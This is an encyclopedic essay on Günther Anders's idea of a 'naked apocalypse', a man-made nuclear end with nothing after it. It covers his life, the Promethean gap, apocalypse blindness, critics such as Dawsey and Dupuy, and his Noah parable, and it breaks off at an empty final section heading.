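# Günther Anders's "apocalypse without kingdom": a man-made end of the world with nothing after it

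## Who Anders was and where the idea comes from

"Apocalypse without kingdom" (in German, *Apokalypse ohne Reich*) is the philosopher Günther Anders's name for an end of the world that people bring about themselves and that nothing follows. Jewish and Christian writers had foretold a catastrophe followed by God's reign, and revolutionaries later expected a just society to follow instead. Anders (1902–1992) argued that nuclear weapons had made possible a catastrophe with nothing after it. In his essay, published in English as *Apocalypse without Kingdom* (2019), he also called it the "naked apocalypse", one that "consists of mere downfall".

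The essay uses several religious terms. *Apocalypse* comes from the Greek for an unveiling. In the Book of Daniel and the Revelation of John, a seer receives a vision of how the present world will end, and the word later came to mean the ending itself. Anders uses it for the destruction of the human world. The *kingdom* is the reign of God that the vision promises afterwards, which Christians ask for when they pray "thy kingdom come". *Eschatology* means a doctrine of how history ends and what, if anything, comes next. The *Parousia* is the second coming of Christ. The first Christians expected it within their lifetimes, and Anders quotes the promise behind that expectation, Jesus's assurance to his disciples that the Son of Man would come before they had gone through all the cities of Israel. He did not come, and theologians still discuss the "delayed Parousia".

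Anders calls himself a disbeliever in the essay. He turned to the early Christians because he thought they were the only people before his own generation who had to keep insisting that the world would end, even though the predicted end kept failing to arrive.

### From Husserl's seminar to the campaign against the bomb

Anders came from Breslau, now Wrocław in Poland. His parents, Clara and William Stern, were well-known psychologists. William is remembered today mainly for his work on the intelligence quotient. Anders began using his pen name around 1930. He studied at Freiburg under Martin Heidegger and Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, a philosophy that starts from the close description of experience. Husserl supervised his doctorate, according to *Utopia Inverted* (2019), a special issue of the journal Thesis Eleven on Anders.

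Anders tried and failed to build an academic career. In Berlin he wrote for a newspaper and moved in the circle of the playwright Bertolt Brecht. When the Reichstag burned in February 1933, he left at once for Paris because, according to Dries (2019), his name was in Brecht's telephone book. In 1936 he moved to the United States, where he lived on odd jobs, including private tutoring, factory work and a spell in Hollywood's costume stores. His marriage to Hannah Arendt, later famous as a political theorist, had ended by then. In 1950 he moved to Vienna, the home city of his second wife, Elisabeth Freundlich, and stayed there for the rest of his life.

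Hiroshima was the turning point in Anders's life. He dated a new age from 6 August 1945, the day of the bombing, but for some time he could not write about it. Pollman, in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*, quotes him as saying that imagination, thinking, and even mouth and skin "were on strike". Once he could write about the bomb, he also organised against it. He travelled to Japan as a delegate to an international conference against atomic and hydrogen bombs and published his diary of the journey in 1959. He then exchanged letters with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had taken part in the Hiroshima mission and could not overcome his guilt. The published letters became a bestseller. Costello (2014), in *Publishing Words to Prevent Them from Becoming True*, reads Anders as an activist first and a theorist second, whose writings were meant to make resistance imaginable. In December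 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident, Anders called for violence against the nuclear lobby, and even close companions would not follow him.

### The Promethean gap

The idea of a naked apocalypse rests on an earlier book, Anders's *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956). The University of Minnesota Press published the first English translation, by Christopher John Müller, in December 2025, according to a notice on the blog Progressive Geographies, *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025). Anders told his friend Herbert Marcuse that the volume was "cobbled together", and it does wander, from television to Samuel Beckett's *Waiting for Godot*, but a single idea connects its parts.

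The book opens with a diary entry from 1942, in which Anders visits a museum of technology in California with a companion. When one of the complicated machines starts up, his companion lowers his eyes, falls silent and hides his hands behind his back, as if they were too clumsy and outdated to be seen beside the machines. Anders called this feeling "Promethean shame", and he knew it from his own time working in a factory.

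Anders held that the human faculties of making, imagining, feeling and taking responsibility each have their own capacity, and that some can stretch further than others. Industry has enlarged the capacity to make things beyond any visible limit, while the capacity to imagine, feel and take responsibility has barely grown. Anders called this difference the *Promethean gap*, after the Titan of Greek myth who gave human beings fire. He saw Prometheus as a creature split between a god's power and a human being's limited comprehension, rather than as a hero.

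*Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) lists the pairs that Anders distinguished: making and imagining, doing and feeling, knowledge and conscience, and the manufactured device and the human body. The hydrogen bomb is the clearest example of the first two. "We can make hydrogen bombs but are insufficiently able to imagine the consequences", Anders wrote, and he added that people can bomb hundreds of thousands but cannot mourn them sufficiently or feel remorse for them. The failure has to do with size, since someone who grieves for one dead neighbour does not grieve a hundred thousand times as much for a dead city, and may well grieve less. In a later text, quoted in *Der Begriff der Geschichte bei Günther Anders* (Mosshammer, 2012), Anders called his contemporaries "inverted utopians" because they cannot imagine what they make, whereas utopians cannot make what they imagine.

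Two further claims in the 1956 book turn this general complaint about technology into an argument about the end of the world. The first is that the bomb cannot be understood as a means to an end. A tool serves a purpose larger than itself, but Anders thought that even the bomb's smallest effect would exceed any political or military purpose someone might have in using it. The second is that after Hiroshima humanity as a whole could be killed, and he took this to be a new fact about the species. The old saying was that all human beings are mortal, and the Nazi extermination camps, as Anders put it, had already made a mockery of it by turning death into a matter of reliable machinery.

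### Apocalypse blindness

If people cannot imagine the destruction of a single city, they are even less able to imagine the destruction of everything. Anders called this *apocalypse blindness*. People know that the catastrophe is possible but cannot grasp it in thought or feeling, and more information would not change that. To explain why, he borrowed from the psychology of perception, where a stimulus too faint to reach awareness is called subliminal. He called the atomic danger "supraliminal", meaning too large to register.

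Dries and Walker (2023), in *Endzeitstimmungsbild*, a reappraisal of Anders's nuclear writings, highlight a comparison that shows the political problem. Nineteenth-century workers felt poverty in their own bodies and needed nobody to point it out, whereas atomic misery hardly feels like misery. Other things make the danger even harder to see. People get used to it, and politicians play it down. Missiles let a crew kill from another continent without hatred, and the division of labour spreads the work of destruction over so many people that it also divides up the conscience. Anders did not think the condition entirely hopeless, though, and one part of the bomb essay in the English edition, Anders's *The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025), is titled "Development of Moral Imagination and the Plasticity of Feeling".

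Anders took no measurements to support his diagnosis of blindness, and some evidence from the period seems to count against it. Costello cites opinion polls from late-1950s West Germany, where most people rejected nuclear armament and told interviewers that atomic weapons meant death and annihilation. Anders could answer that people can say these words without grasping them, and the fears did recede within a few years while the weapons stayed. But that answer is too easy, because it would let him count both the silent and the frightened as blind. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that alarm about the bomb is hard to keep up and seldom in proportion to what people know.

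### Technology or capitalism?

Dawsey, who has written on Anders for years and admires him, raises a different objection. If the Promethean gap is part of the human constitution and, as Anders says, nobody is immune, then the worker who assembles a warhead and the shareholder who profits from it suffer from the same defect, and the conflict between them is ignored. Anders more or less invited this criticism. He wrote in 1956 that Marx had declared the economy to be our fate, but that today our fate is technology, and that it would be absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. Dawsey asks what has become of competition, the accumulation of capital and the profit motive that shapes which technologies get built, and who is supposed to resist. He suspects a "fetishism of technology", which treats machines as powers in their own right and overlooks the people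 with an interest in them. He also notes that the mid-1950s were boom years, when class analysis was easy to drop.

The objection largely succeeds against the 1956 book. But Dawsey deliberately leaves aside untranslated material, where Anders has more to say. In a 1964 speech, which Mosshammer summarises, Anders named capitalism's drive for power and expansion as one cause of the danger of war, and the arms industry as a particularly bad case of it. Elsewhere he argued that the industry produces tension in the world because it needs it, rather than arming in response to it. He wanted workers to strike over what they made as well as over pay. He also came to distrust the word "humanity" in this context. He wrote that it is misleading to speak of humanity's suicide, because particular people would be killing others, and he called one chapter "Atomic Murder – Not Suicide". In a 1972 review,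 the essayist Jean Améry praised Anders for avoiding both the naive position that merely fears technology and the one that sees only economics.

Many on the left believed that nuclear technology served more humane purposes on the Soviet side of the Iron Curtain. Anders rejected this belief, according to an article in the German weekly Jungle World. One can fairly reply to Dawsey that the Soviet Union built hydrogen bombs even though it had abolished private ownership of its factories. Anders was not always even-handed. In the 1964 speech he excused the Chinese bomb as a mere reaction and blamed the West for most of the provocation. He also did not explain how capitalism as a whole should change. He had little to say about who would resist, beyond scattered initiatives, and admitted that a humanity united against the bomb was a "pure postulate". Dawsey's question about the cause of the danger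 and its remedy therefore stays open, but a nuclear war would leave no kingdom behind it whichever man is right about the cause.

### The text and its readers

Anders collected his shorter writings on the bomb in *Endzeit und Zeitenende* (1972), a title that means "time of the end and end of time". The second edition, with a new preface but otherwise the same text, was called *Die atomare Drohung* (1981), "the atomic threat". The essay "Apokalypse ohne Reich" is almost certainly part of the book's last chapter, "Die Frist", "the respite", Anders's word for a stretch of time defined by the end that limits it. The 2003 printing lists eleven chapters, and neither "Apokalypse ohne Reich" nor "Endzeit und Zeitenende" is among them. However, the phrase "Apokalypse ohne Reich" occurs on page 207, and Mosshammer's citations place the discussion of the respite from page 170 onwards. In the English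 translation, the essay's closing passage, on the time of the end and the end of time, follows a row of asterisks and has no heading. Mosshammer dates the writings in the collection to the years 1958 to 1967, which does not settle the exact year of this essay.

The book came out at a bad moment. By 1972 the protest movement that Anders had helped shape in the 1950s and 1960s had withered, and the Vietnam War and pollution had drawn attention away from the bomb. Dries and Walker add that Anders hurt the book's reception himself with an unwieldy title, a pessimistic tone, and a provocation in 1968. That year he reversed Marx's famous thesis, telling students who wanted to change the world that it was at least as urgent to interpret the changes already under way. The first printing was 3,300 copies.

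NATO's 1979 decision to station new nuclear missiles in Western Europe brought Anders new readers. A reviewer reported that visitors to the 1981 German Protestant church congress in Hamburg had "rediscovered" Anders, with thousands reading him there and working groups discussing his theses. The retitled edition went through four more printings by 1986, and total sales had passed 13,000 by the end of the decade. After that, few copies sold.

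A French translation of the book followed in 2006–07 and a Japanese one in 2016. Only single pieces from it have appeared in English, including "Apocalypse without Kingdom", which the art journal e-flux published in February 2019 with an introduction that connects it to ecological devastation. English readers could read the essay almost seven years before the book it builds on. The translator renders *Frist* as "period" or "finite period", and notes that "deadline" would also work.

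## How the naked apocalypse differs from earlier ideas of the end

At the start of the essay, Anders claims that hardly anyone before his generation had thought of an end that is mere downfall. People had thought a great deal about how the world might end or improve, but he believed that none of this had prepared them for the bomb. The table sorts the positions he discusses by whether their holders expect a catastrophe and whether they expect a good state of affairs. Anders does not arrange his material this way, so the table is only an aid to reading him.

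| Position | Catastrophe? | Good state? | What comes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Christianity | Yes | Yes | God's kingdom |
| Communist revolution | Yes | Yes | The classless society |
| Faith in progress | No | Yes | More of the improvement already under way |
| Stoic cycles | Yes, repeatedly | No | The same world again |
| Naked apocalypse | Yes | No | Nothing |

Cyclical views of time are harder to classify. Some Stoics taught that the universe periodically burns up and starts over, and Anders remarks that for them "end" meant the same as "beginning". They expected a catastrophe and no lasting improvement, so the two questions alone would group their view with the naked apocalypse. The table needs its last column to separate the two, because the Stoics expected everything to happen again after the fire. "Without kingdom" is too weak a name for Anders's idea, since he means an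 end with nothing at all after it.

The table leaves out one combination, in which there is neither a catastrophe nor a good state and time just goes on. Anders thinks Christian history drifted towards this. By expecting a final end, Christians turned time from a circle into a one-way street, but the end did not come, and history became "the principle of 'and so on'". People came to rely on endless time more firmly than on anything else, but he writes that the bomb has destroyed that guarantee.

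### Progress, revolution and nihilism

Anders regards faith in progress as the greatest obstacle to thinking about a naked apocalypse, because it is the exact reverse, a "kingdom without apocalypse". Its believers held that history necessarily improves, so the better future has always already begun. They saw no need for a catastrophe, which had mattered only as the way into the kingdom. Anders finds this belief in the phrase "God's own country". He wonders, without giving evidence, whether the Russian Revolution disgusted Americans less because it was communist than because it contradicted their conviction that a better world needs no upheaval.

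In his unpublished papers, Anders explains more fully why people wanted to believe in progress. Mackowitz (2017), in *Die Lethargie der Hoffenden*, quotes notes in which he calls the idea a means of "self-reassurance". He argued that in a competitive economy each firm plans its own profit but nobody plans society as a whole, and that people could bear this disorder only if they trusted it to lead somewhere good. He counted Adam Smith's invisible hand and Darwin's survival of the fittest as part of this faith. He granted that "progress" had been a weapon against aristocrats and clergy before the French Revolution. Afterwards, he thought, the middle class used the word to prevent real change, as if everything would work out by itself.

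The notes also contain a remark that is hard to reconcile with the essay. Anders wrote there that progress has "only a better, but no optimum". People who expect endless improvement without a final state do not, strictly speaking, expect a kingdom. In the essay he avoids this problem with the paradox that the kingdom keeps arriving and is therefore already here. That describes the complacency of some believers in progress well enough, but many others have expected only that their grandchildren would live longer.

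Anders finds an older version of the idea that the kingdom has already arrived in Augustine, who, he says, identified the Church with the City of God and so made the hope for the Second Coming superfluous. This is too simple, since Augustine devoted the last books of *The City of God* to the final judgement and what follows it. The literary scholar Klaus Vondung, who wrote a history of apocalyptic thought in Germany, reads Augustine in almost the opposite way. According to VoegelinView's *The Apocalypse in Germany*, a review of the English edition, Vondung credits Augustine with the view that fulfilment belongs to the hereafter and cannot be made into a project within history. Vondung recommends this view over both apocalyptic and progressive dreams. Anders does not discuss it, although it would let a believer keep hoping for the kingdom without expecting either progress or the bomb to bring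 it about.

Revolutionaries, unlike believers in progress, expected a violent break, but they too expected something better to follow. In communist doctrine, as Anders reads it, the revolution plays the part of the apocalypse and the classless society the part of God's kingdom. People have to carry out a revolution, and nobody would do so without that goal, so a revolutionary who tried to imagine the catastrophe alone would have to give up the reason for wanting it. Anders writes that, given the possibility of total destruction, Marx and Paul begin to look like contemporaries, and even the quarrel between believers and atheists loses its importance.

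Anders treats the communist hope as a secularised inheritance from Judaism and Christianity. Vondung doubts "secularisation" as an explanation because he sees no clean line between religious and secular experience. In his view, people in both settings feel the distance between a deficient world and a fulfilled one and express it in similar images. Anders can accept this with little change to his argument, because his comparison depends only on the shared pattern of catastrophe and kingdom, wherever the communists got it.

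In *Untergang als Argument*, the sociologist Bröckling (2023) quotes the philosopher of religion Jacob Taubes, who argued in 1947 that apocalyptic thought is essentially revolutionary if revolution means setting a wholly new world against the existing one. Without the new world, apocalyptic thought is no longer revolutionary in this sense. Bröckling writes that if no Messiah is coming, people can only put off the end, and politics becomes an art of holding back that is conservative in structure. This was difficult for Anders, a man of the left, but he accepted something close to it and called himself "ontologically conservative".

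The nihilists had talked of annihilation for nearly a century, but Anders calls them "good old nihilists", even optimists, compared with his own generation. They wanted to destroy God and the accepted values, and they approved of this destruction, but they never doubted that the world itself would last. Anders mainly has the Russian nihilists in mind, who took their confidence from the natural sciences and so shared the belief in progress that they mocked. He quotes none of them, but the best-known nihilist in Russian fiction supports his point. Bazarov, in Turgenev's *Fathers and Sons* (1862), leaves the building to others because the ground has to be cleared first, which assumes that the ground will still be there.

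Anders allows one precedent, the speculation of "natural philosophers" about heat death, though historians have found others. By the second law of thermodynamics, a closed system runs down towards a state in which no usable energy is left, and nineteenth-century physicists applied this to the universe as a whole. Nothing would follow such an end, so it counts as a naked apocalypse. But nobody causes heat death or can prevent it, and it is so far off that no one alive has to do anything about it. The atomic end was new because it combined the physicists' idea of an end with nothing after it with the revolutionaries' idea of a catastrophe that people make themselves.

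### Six differences from the Christian end

Anders uses the situation of the first Christians as a model for the atomic one, but he also lists six differences. The first Christians had no good reason to expect the end, while people now have every reason to. The mood of the message has changed too, since early preachers announced that the future had already begun and today's news is that "futurelessness" has begun. The preachers had to console believers whose hopes had failed by telling them that whoever died with Christ already had the end behind them, whereas Anders wants people to recognise how near the end is so that they can stop it. Most of the argument depends on the other three differences, which concern who causes the end, what follows it and what becomes of the past.

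In the older accounts, human wickedness provokes the end, but God carries it out. With the bomb, people do both. Anders writes that people used to expect the end because they were guilty, and now they are "guilty of manufacturing the end". On this wording, the guilt begins with building the weapons, before anyone fires them. People would therefore be guilty even of a nuclear war started by a computer error, which Bröckling says greatly worried Cold War planners, because people would have built everything the war required even though nobody chose it.

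Anders is less convincing when he adds that "we" are responsible for deciding whether the world remains or disappears. Most people have never had a say in this, and elsewhere he warned against treating humanity as the culprit. A narrower version of his moral point still holds. An end sent by God calls for repentance and perhaps patience, but if people can cause the end, some people can also refrain, and others can try to force them to.

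Anders writes that "nobody expects the 'kingdom of God' to follow it", not even Christ. As a report of what people believe, this is wrong. In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), an American bestseller, Hal Lindsey worked nuclear war into a timetable that ended with Christ's return. Secular planners also imagined a kind of rescue. Bröckling points out that the strategist Herman Kahn, who declared nuclear war winnable, had to assume that some people on his own side would survive it, since otherwise the threat to fight would not have been credible. Neither example refutes Anders if his claim is about the event itself, which would leave nobody to enter a kingdom or run a recovery. But that claim depends on the war killing everyone, which Anders takes for granted in the essay.

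### The second death

One of the six differences is that the past would be lost too. Pollman explains that Anders calls this a "second death" in the 1956 book. The dead have died once already, but the living remember them, use what they made and carry on what they began. If everyone dies, that ends too. "For if nobody is left to remember anything that was", Anders asks, how would the past differ from what has never been? Dries and Walker quote his image for the result, a "cemetery without survivors", where no one is left to mourn. In the essay he says that the possibility of the end already changes the past, which loses its place in history and even, "sit venia verbo" (if one may say so), its being.

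The phrase "second death" also occurs in the Revelation of John, where it means the fate of the damned after the last judgement. The righteous escape it. In Anders it falls on everyone who has ever lived, whatever they did. He expects the dead to die again at the end, not to rise as Christians believe they will.

Taken literally, his argument fails, because what happened still differs from what never happened, even if nobody remembers it. A child who died of plague in an unrecorded village suffered no less because the death was forgotten. Anders half concedes this when he apologizes for the word "de-ontologized" and when he writes "as if it never happened at all". It is much easier to accept the weaker claim that the point of many things people do lies in what others later make of them. If everyone dies, a law, a cathedral or a line of research loses part of its point, and so does the work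 people did on it centuries ago. An ordinary disaster can cause this loss for one town or one language, but a nuclear war that killed everyone would cause it for all of them at once.

The contrast with older ideas of the end is less sharp than Anders suggests. According to VoegelinView, Vondung finds that apocalyptic writers also tended to annihilate history, since from the viewpoint of the new world everything before it was a meaningless record of disaster. Anders himself writes that Christ's death turned the whole preceding age into something old. But believers could bear to dismiss the past because they expected something better to replace it, whereas nothing would follow an atomic apocalypse.

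### Is "apocalypse" only a metaphor?

Critics repeatedly told Anders that words like "eschatological" and "apocalyptic" belonged to religion, and that he was using them as metaphors for something unrelated to it to borrow a false seriousness and terror. Anders replied that, however sincere the prophets had been, from Daniel to the socialists, there had been no actual threat of the world ending until 1945. The words therefore have their literal sense only now, he argued, and the theologians' apocalypse "turns out to be merely a metaphor in hindsight". He admitted that this would sound like a provocation, but pointed out that Christians had been downgrading the apocalypse for centuries. The most recent example was the theology of Rudolf Bultmann, who moved the decisive event from the end of the world into the life of the individual believer.

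The reply rests on a confusion between false predictions and metaphors. If a forecaster predicts snow and the sun shines, the forecast was false, but "snow" still meant snow. The first Christians were disappointed when their prediction failed because they had meant it literally. Anders variously calls the old expectation a metaphor, a fiction and a delusion, but only "delusion" fits what he is trying to say.

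Anders had no need to claim that everyone before him had spoken figuratively about the apocalypse. He could defend the claim by saying that a word like "apocalypse" is literal only where the event could really happen, but people write quite literally about perpetual-motion machines, which are impossible. This defence would also assume that God could not have ended the world, which believers dispute. Anders insists that "not yet" does not mean "never" for the bomb, and a Christian can say the same of the Second Coming. But the warheads exist whether or not anyone believes in them, and that difference is enough to answer the charge of false seriousness.

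The word "apocalypse" in Anders's title is harder to defend than his tone. "The end of the world" describes the death of everyone accurately enough, but "apocalypse" originally meant an unveiling, and a war that kills everyone reveals nothing to anyone. Alvis (2017) recovers the older meaning in *Transcendence of the Negative* by reading Anders as practising an "apocalyptic phenomenology", a description of experience that attends to the unveiling itself and tries to bring conscience up to the scale of the threat. It unveils the present, in which people have lost imaginative touch with what they do every day and conscience has shrunk to conscientiousness, the virtue of doing one's job properly. On this reading, the word suits Anders's writing better than the war he was writing about. Alvis is also suspicious of projects of global peace and unity, because they leave nothing outside themselves.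 Anders would probably have disagreed, since he wanted all of humanity to rise against the bomb.

### Docked apocalypses and Christian hope

Vondung coined another name for an end without redemption, the *kupierte Apokalypse* or "docked apocalypse", from the German verb for docking a dog's tail. In his typology, an apocalypse has two halves, a corrupt old world and a perfect new one, with a total transformation between them. The docked version lacks the second half. Anders's "naked" apocalypse is the same end, but he thinks that downfall is what remains once the illusions are gone. Vondung sees it as a fragment of a longer story, which suggests that people may want the missing part back.

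In 2023 Vondung still wrote, in *Verzückungen und Untergänge*, that climate change, environmental destruction and war threaten only downfall. Amlinger, Assmann and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *Zur Kritik der Endzeiterzählung* that "full" apocalypses, in which only a few are rescued, have returned in this century. Their examples include hedge-fund managers who build bunkers and far-right writers who look forward to a new order on the ruins of liberal democracy. Because these people expect that they and their kind will survive the collapse, the end they imagine is not naked in Anders's sense, and they have less reason to prevent it.

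The French philosopher Michaël Fœssel objects to the docked apocalypse. According to Soziopolis' *Bücher zur Apokalypse I*, he thinks that people who dwell on the end of the world mistake the end of their own world for it, and that their fears threaten to paralyse politics. The first charge is fair against much cultural pessimism, but it does not apply to a weapon that could kill people in every culture. Dries and Walker also note that Anders knew that thinking about the end of the world was a luxury from the viewpoint of the global South.

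The charge of paralysis has more support. Mackowitz argues that Anders attacks the lethargy of people who hope and then stirs up fears that are just as paralysing. The Innsbruck theologian Palaver makes a similar point in his lecture *Die Welt als Bedrohung* (2019), but is kinder to Anders. He quotes Anders's remark that hope is only another word for cowardice, because whoever hopes leaves the improvement to someone else. Palaver agrees that some hope is like this and keeps people from seeing the danger, but he says that fear without any hope also stops people from acting. He proposes instead a Christian hope that lets people take catastrophe seriously and still act. He finds it in a letter that the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer wrote from a Nazi prison in 1943, recalling Jeremiah's message that people should buy houses and fields even in their nation's worst distress. He also finds it in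 Václav Havel, the Czech dissident and later president, for whom hope was the certainty that something makes sense, however it turns out.

The examples of Bonhoeffer and Havel answer the accusation of cowardice, since neither left action to others and both went to prison for what they did. They do not restore a kingdom after the atomic end, and Palaver does not claim that they do. Havel's hope is that acting now makes sense, which an atheist like Anders could share. Bonhoeffer's example of Jeremiah buying a field depends on a future in this world, because Jeremiah expected people to own fields in that land again after the exile. A naked apocalypse leaves no such future, so anyone who buys a field today as a sign of trust is trusting that it will not happen.

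## Living in the time of the end: why survival so far proves little, and what Anders asks of us

Anders calls the time since Hiroshima a respite. A debtor with three months to pay lives through them differently from any other three months, because the deadline governs what he does. The atomic respite has no fixed end date, but Anders thinks its possible end governs it in the same way. He compares the situation to a sleigh racing towards an abyss, whose passengers are in a catastrophe well before they go over the edge. He also calls the sleigh unstoppable, but he can't quite mean that, since he wants people to stop it.

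Anders distinguishes the *time of the end* from the *end of time*. The time of the end is the age since 1945, in which humanity has been able to destroy itself on any day. The end of time is the destruction itself. Anders drew a duty from this distinction in his theses on Chernobyl, which came out barely two months after the reactor exploded in 1986. Thiltges (2023), in *Compte rendu : Günther Anders, Dix thèses sur Tchernobyl*, quotes him as saying that we are contemporaries of the time of the end and must not become contemporaries of the end of time.

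Anders holds that no other age can replace the time of the end, because people cannot suddenly lose an ability they have. If governments dismantled every warhead, engineers would still know how to build new ones. This claim is a little too strong. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that weapons designers rely on skills they learn by working with other designers, which could die out if nobody designed weapons for long enough. But a country that had lost these skills could redevelop them, and it would know from the start that nuclear weapons can be built.

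Brewer (2026), in *Apocalypse-Blindness and Insight*, finds a contradiction in Anders's larger claim that the bomb was the last real novelty in history. Anders discovered that a single invention can change the basic conditions of human life, but then denied that any later event could do the same. He might answer that later inventions can add new dangers but cannot remove this one. That is plausible, but he has no argument that rules out, for example, a political order in which nobody has a reason to build the weapons.

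### "Not yet" and "never"

Anders sees four similarities between his own generation and the first Christians. Both had to persuade their contemporaries that they were living in a respite, not an ordinary age. Both met with disbelief and scorn. Both regarded the world as merely "still there", the Christians between the Crucifixion and the Second Coming, Anders between Hiroshima and total nuclear war. And both had to stop people from mistaking "not yet" for "never", as he puts it, and treating the delay as proof that nothing was coming.

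The Christians explained the delay by saying that certain things had to happen first. Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians says that a "falling away" must come before the last day, so the world's continuing wickedness was almost a sign that the end was coming. Anders hears people cite the delay as evidence that the worst danger has passed. They say the danger was greatest at the beginning, when one country had a monopoly on the bomb and nobody had experience with it. Since then the powers have learned to deter each other, so "the exam is already behind us". Anders answers that only the building of the means of destruction is behind us. The catastrophe is still ahead, and although it is only a possibility, we face that possibility every day.

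The comparison with the Christians helps Anders less than he thinks. They said "not yet" for centuries and the end did not come, but a belief does not become more credible by surviving every delay. Anders can point to the warheads, but they show only that the catastrophe is possible, and he calls it "even probable". How much we can infer from the delay depends on how large the risk was to begin with.

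A simple calculation illustrates this, using figures that are neither Anders's nor estimates of the real risk. Suppose that the chance of a war that kills everyone is the same in each of the 81 years from 1945 to 2026.

| Risk per year | Chance of surviving 81 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 37% |
| 1% | 44% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 0.02% | Practically zero |

Survival so far is about twice as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1% as it is if the risk is 1%, so it favours the lower figure by only about 2 to 1. A single toss that lands heads is equally weak evidence that a coin has two heads rather than one of each. Yet the two risks give very different chances of survival over the next thousand years. Anders is right that people who feel safe because nothing has happened are relying on very weak evidence.

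Our survival so far does count against the most alarming estimates. If the risk had been 10% a year all along, the chance of surviving this long would have been about one in 5,000. Some philosophers would discount even this evidence, because nobody would be here to consider it if the world had ended. Others think survivors can treat their survival as evidence like any other.

By the same arithmetic, a nuclear apocalypse can remain possible every year without being inevitable. The French philosopher Dupuy, in the summary of his essay on the respite (*Anders et la menace nucléaire*), says that it will necessarily happen and that people can only put it off. If the yearly risk never changes, he is right in the long run, since the chance of surviving for ever is zero. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the yearly risks add up to only 2%, and the chance of surviving for ever is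 about 98%, although no year is free of danger.

However, the risk has to fall fast enough for the yearly risks to have a finite sum. If it went from 1% to a half, a third and a quarter of 1%, and so on, the sum would grow without limit and the end would come eventually, although the chance of surviving the first thousand years would still be about 93%. Anders could reply that a risk which halves every year is a fantasy, and that the risk cannot fall below some level as long as people know how to build the bomb. He may be right, but if that level were one in a million a year, humanity would have an even chance of lasting almost 700,000 years, more than twice as long as our species has existed. Anders is less fatalistic than Dupuy here. He hopes that people can win the struggle again and again and so "make the end times endless".

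### Foretelling the end and refusing to build it

Anders wants people to foretell the end so that it does not come. Dries and Walker quote him calling such people "prophylactic apocalypticists". They look back on the catastrophe in advance, because nobody will be able to afterwards. In 1957 Anders made this a daily exercise. His *Commandments in the Atomic Age* begins by saying that one's first thought on waking should be "Atom", so that nobody starts the day under the illusion that the world around them is stable.

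He also asks people to refuse destructive work. In an essay on a Hippocratic oath for the atomic age, he proposed a "product strike." Before taking any job, those who joined would check whether it served destruction, directly or indirectly. They would quit any job that did and tell others what such jobs involved. He included scientists, whom he accused of hiding behind a false ideal of objectivity.

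Anders saw the difficulties himself. Basic research can serve good and bad purposes alike, and stopping all of it on suspicion might mean losing the good along with the bad. The division of labour leaves many workers unable to tell what they are helping to make. He also called a strike by one person senseless. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 for reasons of conscience, and his colleagues finished the bomb the following summer. He had more influence later, when he helped organise scientists from both sides of the Cold War in the Pugwash conferences. Anders put his hope in a "hydra of good will", many separate initiatives that resist wherever they can, and he told those who despaired to carry on as if they did not.

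### Noah mourns tomorrow's dead

Anders showed how such a prophecy might work in "Die beweinte Zukunft" ("The Future Mourned"), a 1961 short story that retells the story of Noah. According to Heiser's *The Noah Complex* (2023), Noah has planned a hundred arks, but he cannot convince anyone that the flood is coming and tears up the plans. He then puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only someone who has lost a close relative may wear, and goes into the city.

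A crowd gathers and asks who has died. Noah tells them that many people have died, and that they themselves are the dead. They ask when it happened, and he answers, "Tomorrow." He explains that the day after tomorrow the flood will be something that has been, and since nobody will be left to mourn, he has come to mourn tomorrow's dead today. Then he goes home, washes off the ashes and returns to his workshop. That evening a carpenter knocks and offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false". A roofer follows, because it is already raining over the mountains.

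The story fits the atomic danger only in part. An ark saves its passengers from a flood that comes anyway, and the carpenter wants to make false the prediction that everyone will drown. Nobody can build an ark against a war that kills everyone. But Anders can take Noah's method from the story, which gets a few people past their apocalypse blindness by making them feel a familiar grief before the loss has happened.

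Dupuy, in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, builds a theory on this method. He starts by observing that people often don't believe what they know. He takes the precautionary principle to assume that uncertainty keeps people from acting against a catastrophe. But when he wrote, scientists had been warning of global warming for more than a quarter of a century, and he thinks more research would not have made people believe the warnings.

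Dupuy blames the way people picture time. They imagine the future as a tree, and as long as one branch avoids catastrophe, they do not feel threatened. He wants them to think of the future as being as fixed as the past, to imagine looking back on the catastrophe after it has happened, and to let this change what they do now. Time then forms a loop, in which people's picture of the future shapes the actions that bring the future about. Dupuy calls this "projected time", and the practice that goes with it "enlightened doomsaying".

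Dupuy recognizes the obvious objection that nobody can prevent a catastrophe that is fixed. *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022) sets out his answer, which is to fix a moment *after* the catastrophe rather than the catastrophe itself. Suppose Noah announces on Monday that by Friday the flood will necessarily have come. For Dupuy, the truth of a statement about what is necessary depends on when someone makes it. Noah's statement can therefore be true on Monday but false on Friday if no flood has come.

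This may be consistent, but it takes away most of the prophecy's force. A listener who understands it learns that the flood is "necessary" in a sense that allows it not to happen, which is hardly more frightening than an ordinary warning. The carpenter in the parable doesn't think as Dupuy does either. He gets to work because he believes the prophecy can still turn out false, so he sees another possible future. People also buy fire insurance without believing their house is certain to burn down.

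*Diabolical Diagramming* adds the political objection that Dupuy's method works only if people coordinate around a shared picture of the future, which those who profit from fossil fuels have no reason to do. Anyone who notices this may lose heart. The paper also cites the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, who objects that Dupuy never translates his ideas into politics and that his readers might do nothing and hope for luck. Dupuy does not want fatalism. According to Declerck and Macraigne, in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, he faults the French "collapsologists" Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens, who expect industrial society to break down, for closing off the future. His own prophecy has to make doom seem certain enough to frighten people while leaving them able to avert it, and it is hard to see how it can do both for long.

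Heiser doubts that Noah's method suits the present. Billionaires who build bunkers are not blind to the apocalypse, he notes, but they would rather escape it than work with others to prevent it. He compares Noah with the climate activists of the German group Letzte Generation (Last Generation), who glued themselves to roads. He respects their courage but thinks they should have confronted the rich and powerful instead of annoying suburban drivers. Noah's listeners, by contrast, could help him once they believed him.

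### Why Anders speaks of murder

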